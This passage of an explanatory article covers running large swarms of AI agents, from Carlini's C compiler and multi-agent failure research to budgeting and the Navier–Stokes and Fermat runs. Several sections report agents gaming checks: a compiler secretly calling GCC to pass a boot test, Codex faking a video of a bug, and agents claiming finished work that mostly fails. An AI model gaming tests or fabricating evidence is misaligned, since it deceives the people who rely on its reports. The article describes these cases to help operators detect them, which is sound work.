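Carlini also adapted the tests to the agents' weaknesses. Long output would have filled their context windows, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the details to a file. Each error appeared on one line with the word ERROR, which made it easy to search for. The agents kept track of time poorly and could spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample on every run, so it could detect when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so together they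 covered all the tests.

### Splitting one large failure

The approach stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. A kernel build is one giant task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler known to compile the kernel correctly. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the problem was in at least one of them, and the test could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow down the source.

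Suppose a selection contains 64 files and the new compiler compiles one of them incorrectly. Compiling half of them with GCC shows which half contains that file, and repeating this finds it in six steps. Different agents had different selections, so they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another search.

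The same idea may help with other large jobs that fail as a whole, provided a trusted version exists and its parts can be swapped with the new ones. A company often has such a version when it is replacing an old program, but usually not when it is building something new.

### What the compiler could and couldn't do

The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, as well as the databases PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that couldn't compile any large real project.

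The compiler still couldn't replace an ordinary one. Some projects failed to build, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of making a program, were unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. New features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked, and Carlini tried to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed.

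Agents can pass a test without doing what it was meant to check. In one case, Linux needed 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes to start on x86 processors, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60. The agents had their compiler call GCC, an existing compiler, for that part, so Linux started even though their own compiler couldn't do the whole job.

A swarm tends to produce whatever its tests reward. Carlini writes that the check must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. An operator who cares about speed or readable code needs to measure those too. The model's limits probably also mattered, since one agent did work on making the compiled programs faster. It also helps to keep some tests hidden and check the results for shortcuts, as Cursor did with its SQLite runs.

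InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* reports one critic's point that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways around problems that stopped all 16 agents. It also reports that others noted the model had learned from existing compilers. Both points are fair, because although the agents wrote the code, much of the success depended on Carlini's tests and on the choice of a kind of program that people had already built many times.

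### How teams of agents fail

Research on why such systems fail began with much weaker models. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a list of 14 types of failure. Six experts first studied about 150 records of agents' work. OpenAI's o1 model then used the list to label most of a collection of 1,642 records from seven systems.

| Category | Share of failures | Common examples |
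|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps; not recognizing when the task is finished |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning; drifting off the task |
| Checking | 23.5% | Accepting a wrong result; checking only part of the work |

The seven systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Because they used GPT-4-era models, these rates are mainly of historical interest. The rates also depend heavily on which systems the researchers chose, but the types of failure are still useful to know.

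Many of the systems had a checking agent that did very little. One system, ChatDev, wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but didn't follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate improved by 15.6%.

Weak checking remained a problem with later models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to three of them and found that approving a bad result was the failure that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually passed some kind of check.

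An agent's claim that it has finished is even weaker evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its submissions passed an outside check.

Other agents don't often fix a mistake either. *MASIF* (2026) traced what happened to errors that arose partway through multi-agent runs. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. A coordinator intervened in 9.8%, and a fellow worker repaired the damage in only 1.4%. *MASIF* describes the help from other agents as substantial, but the low figures give operators a reason to assign someone to check.

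The MAST systems had a shared workspace and a coordinator, so the list doesn't cover every swarm. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents with private contexts can't lose a shared conversation, but they have other problems, such as never discovering that another agent has an ability they need.

### Adding faults on purpose

It is hard to tell from records of failures what caused them. An alternative is to add a known fault and see whether the system recovers. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 types of fault, including false statements, missing information and repeated messages. It tested three systems, each running on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. For the tasks that a system could normally solve, it measured how many the system still solved after the fault was added.

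In MetaGPT, agents with different roles write software in a fixed sequence. In Table-Critic, one agent answers a question about a table, another judges the answer, and the system revises it if the judge finds a mistake.

| Added fault | MetaGPT, still solved | Table-Critic, still solved |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that agents can't carry out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
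| Vague or contradictory instructions | Up to 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent completely | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that a loop of checking and revising protects against many faults that ruin a fixed sequence. That is plausible, but the two systems also had different tasks, so the numbers don't isolate the loop's effect. The low scores for vague instructions are partly unavoidable. If "sort by revenue" becomes "organize the data appropriately", even a perfect agent has to guess.

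In the experiment in the last row, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent without checking, then put errors into the answers. GPT-5 followed the instruction and approved nearly all of the altered answers. DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, often ignored it and caught the errors. A more obedient model can therefore be a worse reviewer when its instructions are bad, so checking a reviewer's prompt for phrases that discourage objections is worthwhile.

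Problems with message delivery did the least damage. MetaGPT still solved over 93% of its tasks when messages repeated, went in circles or reached the wrong agents, because ordinary software filtered them out before any model processed them. The harness should probably handle as many faults as possible this way.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* also found that faulty agents did less harm in hierarchical teams, which lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. This fits Kim and colleagues' estimate that teams with a coordinator amplify errors less. In the best case, adding an agent to inspect and correct messages recovered 96.4% of the errors.

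### When agents write their own tests

An agent that writes a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but an agent misreads this as "more than $50". Its program charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, and its test checks for that charge, so the test passes.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how the order in which models write code and tests affects fault detection. They collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the problem.

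When a model writes tests for existing code, the code seems to influence which outputs the model treats as correct. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models were given a buggy program and wrote tests for it. A useful test should fail on the buggy version and pass on the corrected one, but only about 3% of the tests did.

A swarm can avoid some of this by having one agent write tests from the original request before another writes the code. Neither agent should be able to change the tests later without review. But 25% is still low, and two copies of a model may misread an unclear request in the same way. Examples from the user, such as what a $50 order should cost, give a check that doesn't depend on the model's interpretation.

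### Faults in shared tools

A self-made tool can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In *Beyond Task Completion*, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 made 222 tools, 215 of which scored zero on tests with hidden inputs. These tools ran without crashing, and the harness didn't flag them because it checked the answers to tasks, not the tools. Handwritten versions passed all the hidden tests, so the tests were reasonable.

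This case is extreme because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the agents solved only about a third of their tasks. Stronger models should make better tools, but the study shows that an operator can't judge a tool by whether it runs.

Sharing a tool makes a fault less likely but lets it affect more agents. Suppose fifty agents need a tool, and each new version has a 1% chance of a serious fault. If every agent writes its own, there is a 39% chance that at least one version is faulty, but usually only one agent's work is affected. If they share one version, the chance of a fault is only 1%, but it would affect the work of all fifty.

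The average number of affected agents is the same in both cases, half an agent per job. But fifty agents with the same faulty tool will agree with each other, so comparing their results won't reveal the fault. The advantage of sharing is that one careful test protects all fifty agents and one repair fixes the tool for everyone. It therefore makes sense to test a tool more thoroughly before sharing it, using inputs that its maker hasn't seen. If the harness records which version produced each result, the operator can find and redo the affected work after discovering a fault.

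Agents may also work around a poor tool without reporting it. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) examined code that agents wrote using libraries written by other agents. Of the lines in which agents rebuilt something themselves, 41% duplicated a feature that was already in the library but was hidden or broken. If several agents rebuild the same function, the shared version is probably worth checking.

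### Containing damage

Some errors will get past every check, so an operator also has to limit what those errors can affect. Running each agent in a separate sandbox helps keep its mistakes away from the others. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down its own loop with a command that ended every program of a certain type. Because that agent was in its own container, the other 15 could carry on. The Bun agents at first shared one copy of the repository, so they lacked this protection.

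Each agent should have only the permissions its task requires. A worker that edits ten files rarely needs to delete a database or publish software, and a reviewer may need only read access. Instructions are a poor substitute for restricted permissions because, as Jarmak points out, a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's abilities. A 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents and Hugging Face showed that containment failures can also affect other organizations.

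A review also has to be able to stop a change. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records an objection from one that blocks the next step until someone resolves the objection. An operator can test whether reviews block changes by submitting one that reviewers should reject and seeing whether it gets merged.

Git makes it fairly easy to undo changes to code, but agents may also be able to alter data. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and the data needed to restore it. Backups are much safer when stored where no agent's access keys work.

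Payments and emails can't be undone in the same way. If a worker crashes just after making a payment, its replacement may have no record of the payment and make it again. One remedy is to give the payment an identification number before sending it. If the replacement uses the same number, the payment service can recognize the repeat. Requiring a person's approval is safer for actions that are both irreversible and important.

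Finally, the operator needs a way to stop the whole run that doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation. The harness should be able to end every worker, including any that other workers started, and withdraw their access keys. Some workers may have changes in transit when the run is stopped, or may keep going after the harness has given their task to another worker. Jarmak's solution is to number each assignment and have the repository refuse changes that carry an old number. The stop procedure should be tested on a small run first, when a failure would do little damage.

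## Budgeting tokens, money and human attention

Most of a swarm's direct cost is for tokens, which fall into four groups:

total cost = p_c·C + p_w·W + p_v·V + p_r·R

C is the number of tokens coordinators use, W the number workers use on results the operator keeps, V the number used for checking, and R the number used for repeated work, such as failed attempts. Each p is the average price of a token in that group. Machines and people's time cost extra.

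The average price per token depends on the model and on the share of tokens it writes. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so an agent that reads nine tokens for each one it writes costs an average of $11.20 per million.

Repeated work is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary worker activity in the records. It can also make a cheaper model more expensive overall, so the cost per accepted result is a better guide than the cost per token. Suppose each attempt at a task costs 10 cents with a cheap model and 25 cents with a better one, and each check costs 20 cents. If reviewers accept half of the cheap model's attempts, an accepted result costs (10 + 20)/0.5 = 60 cents. If they accept 90% of the better model's attempts, it costs (25 + 20)/0.9 = 50 cents.

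### Rereading and cached text

Because an agent rereads its whole prompt at every step, a long-running one pays for its history many times over. Suppose an agent starts with b tokens of background, such as instructions and design notes, and each step adds a tokens. Over k steps, it reads this many tokens:

k·b + a·k(k − 1)/2

The second term, the history, grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples this term. If n workers share the steps equally, the history term falls to a·k(k/n − 1)/2, at most 1/n of its original size. The background term stays the same because every step still includes the background.

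Many companies charge much less for cached text, meaning text at the start of a prompt that the model has recently processed. This greatly reduces the cost of running a long-running agent, since nearly everything in its prompt has been sent before. Companies usually charge full price the first time a new agent sends its background text, unless another agent has recently sent exactly the same text.

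The table shows the reading costs for an invented job of 200 steps, with 50,000 tokens of background and 2,000 new tokens per step. New text costs $8 per million tokens, and cached text costs a tenth of that.

| Arrangement | No discount | Each agent reuses its own text | Agents also share the cached background |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 200 steps | $398 | $43 | $43 |
| Ten agents, 20 steps each | $110 | $17 | $14 |
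| 200 agents, one step each | $80 | $80 | $8 |

Without a discount for reused text, using more agents always lowers the reading cost. If the discount applies only when agents reuse their own text, 200 agents cost nearly twice as much as one, and ten is close to the cheapest number. If agents can also share the background text, 200 agents are cheapest again, but the calculation leaves out the briefs a coordinator would have to write for them and the results it would have to read.

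The caching discount depends on how prompts are laid out and when they are sent. Caches normally match text from the beginning, so the shared background should come first and each worker's own brief after it. A worker's name or the current time on the first line can make the rest count as new. If all 200 agents start in the same second, most of them may be billed at full price because the background isn't cached yet. Caches also expire, so if an agent waits an hour for a test, its history may be billed at full price again.

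### The SQLite bills

Cursor's SQLite runs show how much the choice of models can matter. Lin reports that the cost ranged from $1,339 to $10,565, although all four combinations of models eventually passed the whole test suite. These are the cheapest and most expensive runs, with the coordinators' costs worked out by subtraction:

| | GPT-5.5 in every role | Opus 4.8 coordinating, Composer 2.5 working |
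|---|---|---|
| Workers | $9,373 | $411 |
| Coordinators | $1,192 | $928 |
| Total | $10,565 | $1,339 |
| Workers' share of the cost | 89% | 31% |

The two coordinator bills are fairly similar, so the workers account for 97% of the difference in cost.

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. This is to be expected, because a coordinator can describe a task in a few paragraphs, but the worker has to read the relevant files, write the code, run the tests and try again when they fail.

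In the cheaper run, the coordinator still accounted for about two-thirds of the bill because its tokens were far more expensive. For example, if a coordinator uses 10% of the tokens at 20 times the workers' price per token, its share of the cost is (0.1 × 20)/(0.1 × 20 + 0.9), or 69%. With GPT-5.5 in every role, token prices were the same for coordinators and workers, so each role's share of the cost was much closer to its share of the tokens.

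Lin argues that only a few parts of a large job need the best model, such as initially dividing the work, making design decisions and weighing some of the trade-offs. After that, a cheaper model can follow detailed instructions. The results support this for SQLite, but the agents had a detailed manual. With a vaguer goal, workers would probably have to make more of the difficult decisions themselves. Composer is also Cursor's own model, so the $411 partly reflects a price Cursor sets.

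The coordinator's bill alone can be a misleading guide to the cost of a run. Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it cost slightly less as coordinator because it used less than half as many tokens. However, its Composer workers used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, so the whole run was substantially more expensive. If they used four times as many, for example, the worker bill would rise from $411 to about $1,640, an increase far larger than any saving on coordination.

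Lin doesn't explain why the workers used so many more tokens. Fable may have left them more to work out, or it may have assigned more work, since its database had about twice as many lines of engine code. The difference could also be chance. An operator choosing a coordinator should compare the cost of complete runs, preferably more than one per coordinator.

### Memory, disk, tests and request limits

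Even with an unlimited token budget, the machines may not support more agents. Memory often runs out when many agents run their tests at once. The old version of Bun needed 6,745 MB for one test, so a computer with 64 GB could run only nine copies of that test at a time. The harness can queue heavy tests while other agents continue writing code.

If each agent has its own copy of the repository, and each copy grows to 10 GB after the agent builds the program, 100 agents need a terabyte of disk space. The Bun agents shared copies for this reason. A worker's copy can also be deleted to free space once its changes are merged and the harness has saved anything unfinished.

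Testing can limit a swarm's output however many agents it has. If the full tests take 20 minutes and each change must pass them one at a time, the swarm can merge at most 72 changes a day. Testing five changes together raises the limit to 360. But if each change has a 5% chance of failing, 23% of the groups will fail, and a person or program then has to find the faulty change.

Model providers usually limit how many requests or tokens a customer can send per minute. If the limit is 10 million tokens and each agent sends a 100,000-token prompt every 30 seconds, 50 agents will reach it, and adding more will only make the others wait. The harness should vary the delay before agents retry a rejected request, or they may all retry at once and exceed the limit again.

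### Spending caps and signs of trouble

As with permissions, the harness should enforce spending caps instead of leaving them to the prompt. The starting values below are rules of thumb, and a small trial will usually produce better ones.

| Cap | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Agents at once | Five to ten, with more only if finished work per hour keeps rising |
| Depth | One level of workers, unless the goal is too large for one coordinator to plan |
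| Tokens per task | Three times the average in a trial |
| Tokens for the whole run | One and a half times the estimate from the trial |
| Time per task | Three times the usual time |
| Attempts per task | Three, then a person or a stronger model takes over |

The cap on depth matters because the number of agents can multiply at every level.

Suppose ten sample tasks cost an average of $2 each, including checks. A job with 200 similar tasks should cost about $400, so the cap would be $600. It makes sense to stop adding tasks at about $500 to leave money for merging and checking unfinished work. If the harness counts only completed requests, 100 workers with $1 each of work in progress can take the bill $100 over the cap. The harness can prevent this by reserving each worker's maximum cost before starting that worker.

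A run may need to stop long before it reaches its budget cap. The clearest warning sign is merge conflicts rising faster than the number of tests passed. In Cursor's failed Grok 4.5 run, conflicts kept accelerating and the largest files kept growing.

Every half hour, an operator could record the number of conflicts, the number of newly passed tests and the money spent. If conflicts rise from 100 to 400 between two readings while newly passed tests fall from 300 to 50, most of the additional money is probably going to repeated work. A flat test score alone is weaker evidence, because some of Cursor's successful runs scored poorly for hours before improving sharply. Other warning signs are agents repeatedly changing the same lines, a test that keeps switching between passing and failing, and a rising cost per accepted change.

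It is usually best to pause the run first, then read a few agents' records and correct the instructions. If the shared code is badly tangled, restarting from an earlier version may cost less than repairing it.

### Managing many agents

Adding an agent takes seconds, but someone still has to decide what the swarm should do and whether to accept the results. In *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), the software engineer and writer Patrick McKenzie describes running two or three coding agents by hand, about the most that seemed sensible in a terminal window. McKenzie has since started using Grimm, a tool owned by a client, the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Grimm runs between two and more than 100 copies of Claude, which can message one another. A short message to a manager process is enough to add one or ten agents.

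McKenzie directs the agents mainly through standing instructions in plain English. Under one of these, agents making quick fixes combine them every few hours, because each small pull request adds some overhead. In another example, McKenzie asks who at the company knows a certain system best and has Grimm send that person all of the day's work. This saves McKenzie's time but may take up a colleague's day. The account is one enthusiastic user's experience. The hedge fund also has a large stake in Anthropic, though McKenzie reports holding no individual positions in AI companies.

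A coordinator can take over some of the work of managing agents. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes having to copy bug reports from one agent to another and remember which agent was changing which part of the code. Each project now has one coordinator, which opens a separate conversation for every piece of work and builds nothing itself. For a while, a colored mark on each conversation showed whether it was stuck, needed information or had a change ready for approval.

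With this system, Groth's agents made more commits to an app called Backdrop in two weeks than Groth had made in five years, though commits are a poor measure of progress. Groth still describes being the bottleneck, probably because the coordinator can pass messages between so many busy agents but can't always infer what the app's owner wants.

One person can keep about t/r agents busy, where t is the number of minutes an agent takes to finish a task and r is the number of minutes the person needs to brief it and review the result. If each task takes an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, that is six agents. Adding more will produce a growing queue unless the tasks get longer or the person spends less time on each.

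One of the few measurements of this time comes from Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, who built a program in 78 hours with seven agents, one of which coordinated the others. Zehentleitner personally worked 20 to 24 of those hours, or about three per agent. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, that time is worth $2,000 to $2,400, more than Cursor's cheapest SQLite run. This is one person's estimate for one project, but it suggests that a budget that leaves out people's time can miss a large part of the cost.

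### Using less human review

Tests can replace some human review. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a process with heavy testing and no human review that produced much higher quality than any review-based process Luu had seen. This is a personal comparison rather than an experiment, and Luu spent a decade at a company whose testing methods suit AI agents well.

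Checking the evidence an agent prepares for its reviewer can take time. Luu once asked Codex, running an early GPT-5 model, to find the change that had caused a bug. It produced a convincing video of the program working before a certain change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser setup to fake the result. A test that the operator or a separate agent prepares in advance is harder to fake and doesn't need a person to watch it.

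Someone can also review a random sample instead of every change. If 60 randomly chosen changes contain no faults, the fault rate is probably below 5%, because at a 5% rate a sample of that size would be free of faults only about 5% of the time. At ten minutes per change, reviewing 60 changes takes ten hours, while reviewing 1,000 takes 167. A sample can easily miss a rare but serious fault, so changes to payments or security still need individual review.

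Time spent at the start of a job is often more valuable than time spent at the end, because a mistake in the plan can affect every worker. For example, the three hours Sumner spent on the Bun translation guide shaped the work on every file.

### What OpenAI gets for its tokens

Some of the most detailed figures on heavy agent use cover OpenAI's research staff. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts from the prices its customers pay, so they probably overstate what the tokens cost the company. Its definition of "researcher" includes managers and people who build research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) attributes the gap to a few people who are comfortable using many agents, while most use them more sparingly.

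*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Willison describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending stayed around $150 from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August, and guesses that access to a new model caused the jump. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day by November.

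The effect on research is much harder to measure. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter in August were the highest since it began counting in January 2025. But the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. An experiment can be a quick check or an expensive training run, so the count is a poor measure of how much researchers learned.

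Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that large increases in AI use bring sharply diminishing returns in research progress. That seems plausible for tokens, because writing code faster doesn't provide more computing power or better ideas. But a count of experiments misses some benefits. For example, one OpenAI team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems because attendance had fallen and agents were good at solving such problems.

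OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. That averages about three agents running throughout each person's workday, far fewer than a swarm of hundreds. The figure measures running time, so an agent stuck in a loop raises it as much as one doing useful work.

Over the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of these agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. OpenAI counted interventions but didn't report their length, and one could be a single sentence or an hour of debugging. If a swarm completed 100 of the longer tasks and half of them each needed one ten-minute intervention, those interventions would take more than eight hours of someone's time.

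## Judging what the largest runs show

In the largest runs, thousands of agents have worked on a single problem. The most striking results from these runs are in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that singularities can form. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth force. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, shrinking as it speeds up so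 that its energy stays finite.

The work began on September 1, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since August 28, and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could message others in their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, so nobody had to guess the answer in advance.

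Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on one of the easier problems, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). They proved that singularities can form in the equations' solutions. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof as a starting point. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's best ideas for new prompts. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

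The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and verify it. The 10,000 agents probably didn't work on Navier–Stokes for the whole 88 hours. If the Euler group started when the others did, it finished with only about 38 of those hours left.

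OpenAI doesn't say whether a coordinator directed the group, how the agents divided the work or whether they shared tools they had written. The agents seem to have worked mostly by themselves. They sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, but 10,000 agents form nearly 50 million pairs. If each message had one recipient, at most about one pair in 18 exchanged a message. The agents also wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent.

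The cost is rather uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars". The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, 130 billion of them for Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. These figures leave out everything the agents read, and the internal model may have cost more to run. AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* repeats a much higher estimate of over $40 million from the newsletter AINews.

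Credit is also disputed. The rumor came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of their progress and used their method on the full problem. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the model had solved Euler in a totally different way, though its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It acknowledges that the pair solved their version of Euler first, but can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped train its models.

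### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and Anthropic's agents were formalizing this known result, which means rewriting the proof in Lean. That is still a huge job, because a proof for human readers skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published work.

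Anthropic published the first complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, after an 11-day run in August. Dozens of agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, writing 13 million lines of Lean and generating about six billion output tokens. They also adapted 106 files from two earlier public projects. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal, but the researcher Tianyi Peng sometimes told the agents what to work on first.

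Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic writes that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they duplicated work. The run succeeded after Anthropic switched to the Prove2Me platform, which Peng's group had designed for this kind of project.

Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent can split a hard statement into parts, and others can look up which parts are ready to prove. Each statement also has a description in plain language, so agents can find and reuse it. They can reuse a proved theorem much as they would a tool they had made themselves, except that Lean has already checked the theorem's proof.

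The agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. One agent had estimated that a lemma (a smaller theorem used as a step) would take days, but another noticed that the proof depended on a major theorem that the project expected to take months. The plans were sometimes too pessimistic. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major part of the proof, but the agents finished it that evening.

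In November, Anthropic repeated the formalization with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much simpler harness. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. Each agent had its own sandbox, with a shell, a file editor and Lean. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes, and submitted proofs through Git, where a grader checked them.

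| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Running time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git, a shared database and a lead agent |
| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
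| Plan | The agents worked it out | 60 statements and a one-sentence sketch |
| Lemmas from the earlier run | None | 47, already proved |

The second run was about nine times as fast, but it's impossible to say how much of that came from having more agents. It also used a newer model, and its agents were given a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), along with the definitions those statements used. In September, choosing good intermediate statements had been a large part of the work.

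The 47 lemmas are harder to assess. They are a tiny fraction of the 29,511 theorems in the September proof, but some theorems took far more work than others. If the 47 included several of the hardest, they could have saved days.

The token counts suggest that 1,000 agents may have been more than the job needed. The November agents wrote an average of about 70,000 tokens each per hour, while the September agents wrote about 230,000 even if "dozens" meant 99. Many of the November agents may have been waiting for Lean to check a file or for another agent to finish a lemma. Each September agent may also have run helpers of its own, which would make its rate look higher. Either way, the November run is better evidence that 1,000 agents can stay coordinated than that a job like this needs so many.

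### How to judge a claim about a swarm

Claims like these should be judged against what one agent could have done with the same budget, but nobody can make that comparison directly for a run as large as Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, one agent writing at the same speed as each of them would need about a century to write as many.

A more practical baseline would divide the same number of tokens among agents that can't communicate, or among 100 groups of 100. If these setups did as well, the messages and the size of the group would have added little. OpenAI's post has no such comparison. The size of the winning group is weak evidence that working together helped, because a group with most of the agents would usually finish first even if they never exchanged a message. For example, if 80% of the agents were in one group and every agent had the same small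 chance of finding the proof, that group would win about 80% of the time.

The November Fermat run would be easier to test, because Anthropic could give the same model the same 60 statements and lemmas with teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Its 100-agent runs shared one machine, and more than half had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Those failures are better evidence of the machine's limits than of the right number of agents.

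Failed runs matter because a company can announce one success after any number of failures. In August, OpenAI presented solutions to ten open problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives roughly $2,000 as the cost of the tokens needed to find them. Willison (2026) reads this as $2,000 for each problem, and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems in all, each of the ten solutions would have cost $20,000 on Willison's reading.

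For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI discloses that all its attempts together used more than twice as many tokens as the successful one. For the September Fermat proof, the 11 days and six billion tokens seem to cover only the run that worked. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

Human help can be easy to miss. OpenAI's staff didn't write the Navier–Stokes proof, but they chose the problem, moved agents to it when the Euler result looked promising, and passed ideas between groups. The rumor also helped, since believing that someone has just solved a problem is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it. Help can also come before a run starts, as with the 60 statements. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the models formalized Fermat's theorem in 30 hours, but not that they began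 with a plan and 47 finished lemmas.

Finally, it matters who or what checked the result. In February, OpenAI shared attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. It initially believed its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after seeing the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis (OpenAI, 2026). A Lean check avoids most of this uncertainty. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that such a check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it.

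Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of Fermat's theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such bugs are a good reason to run a second, independent checker, and Anthropic used two on its September proof. One of them also confirmed that the theorem in the file was the real Fermat's Last Theorem, which was necessary because Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the intended one.

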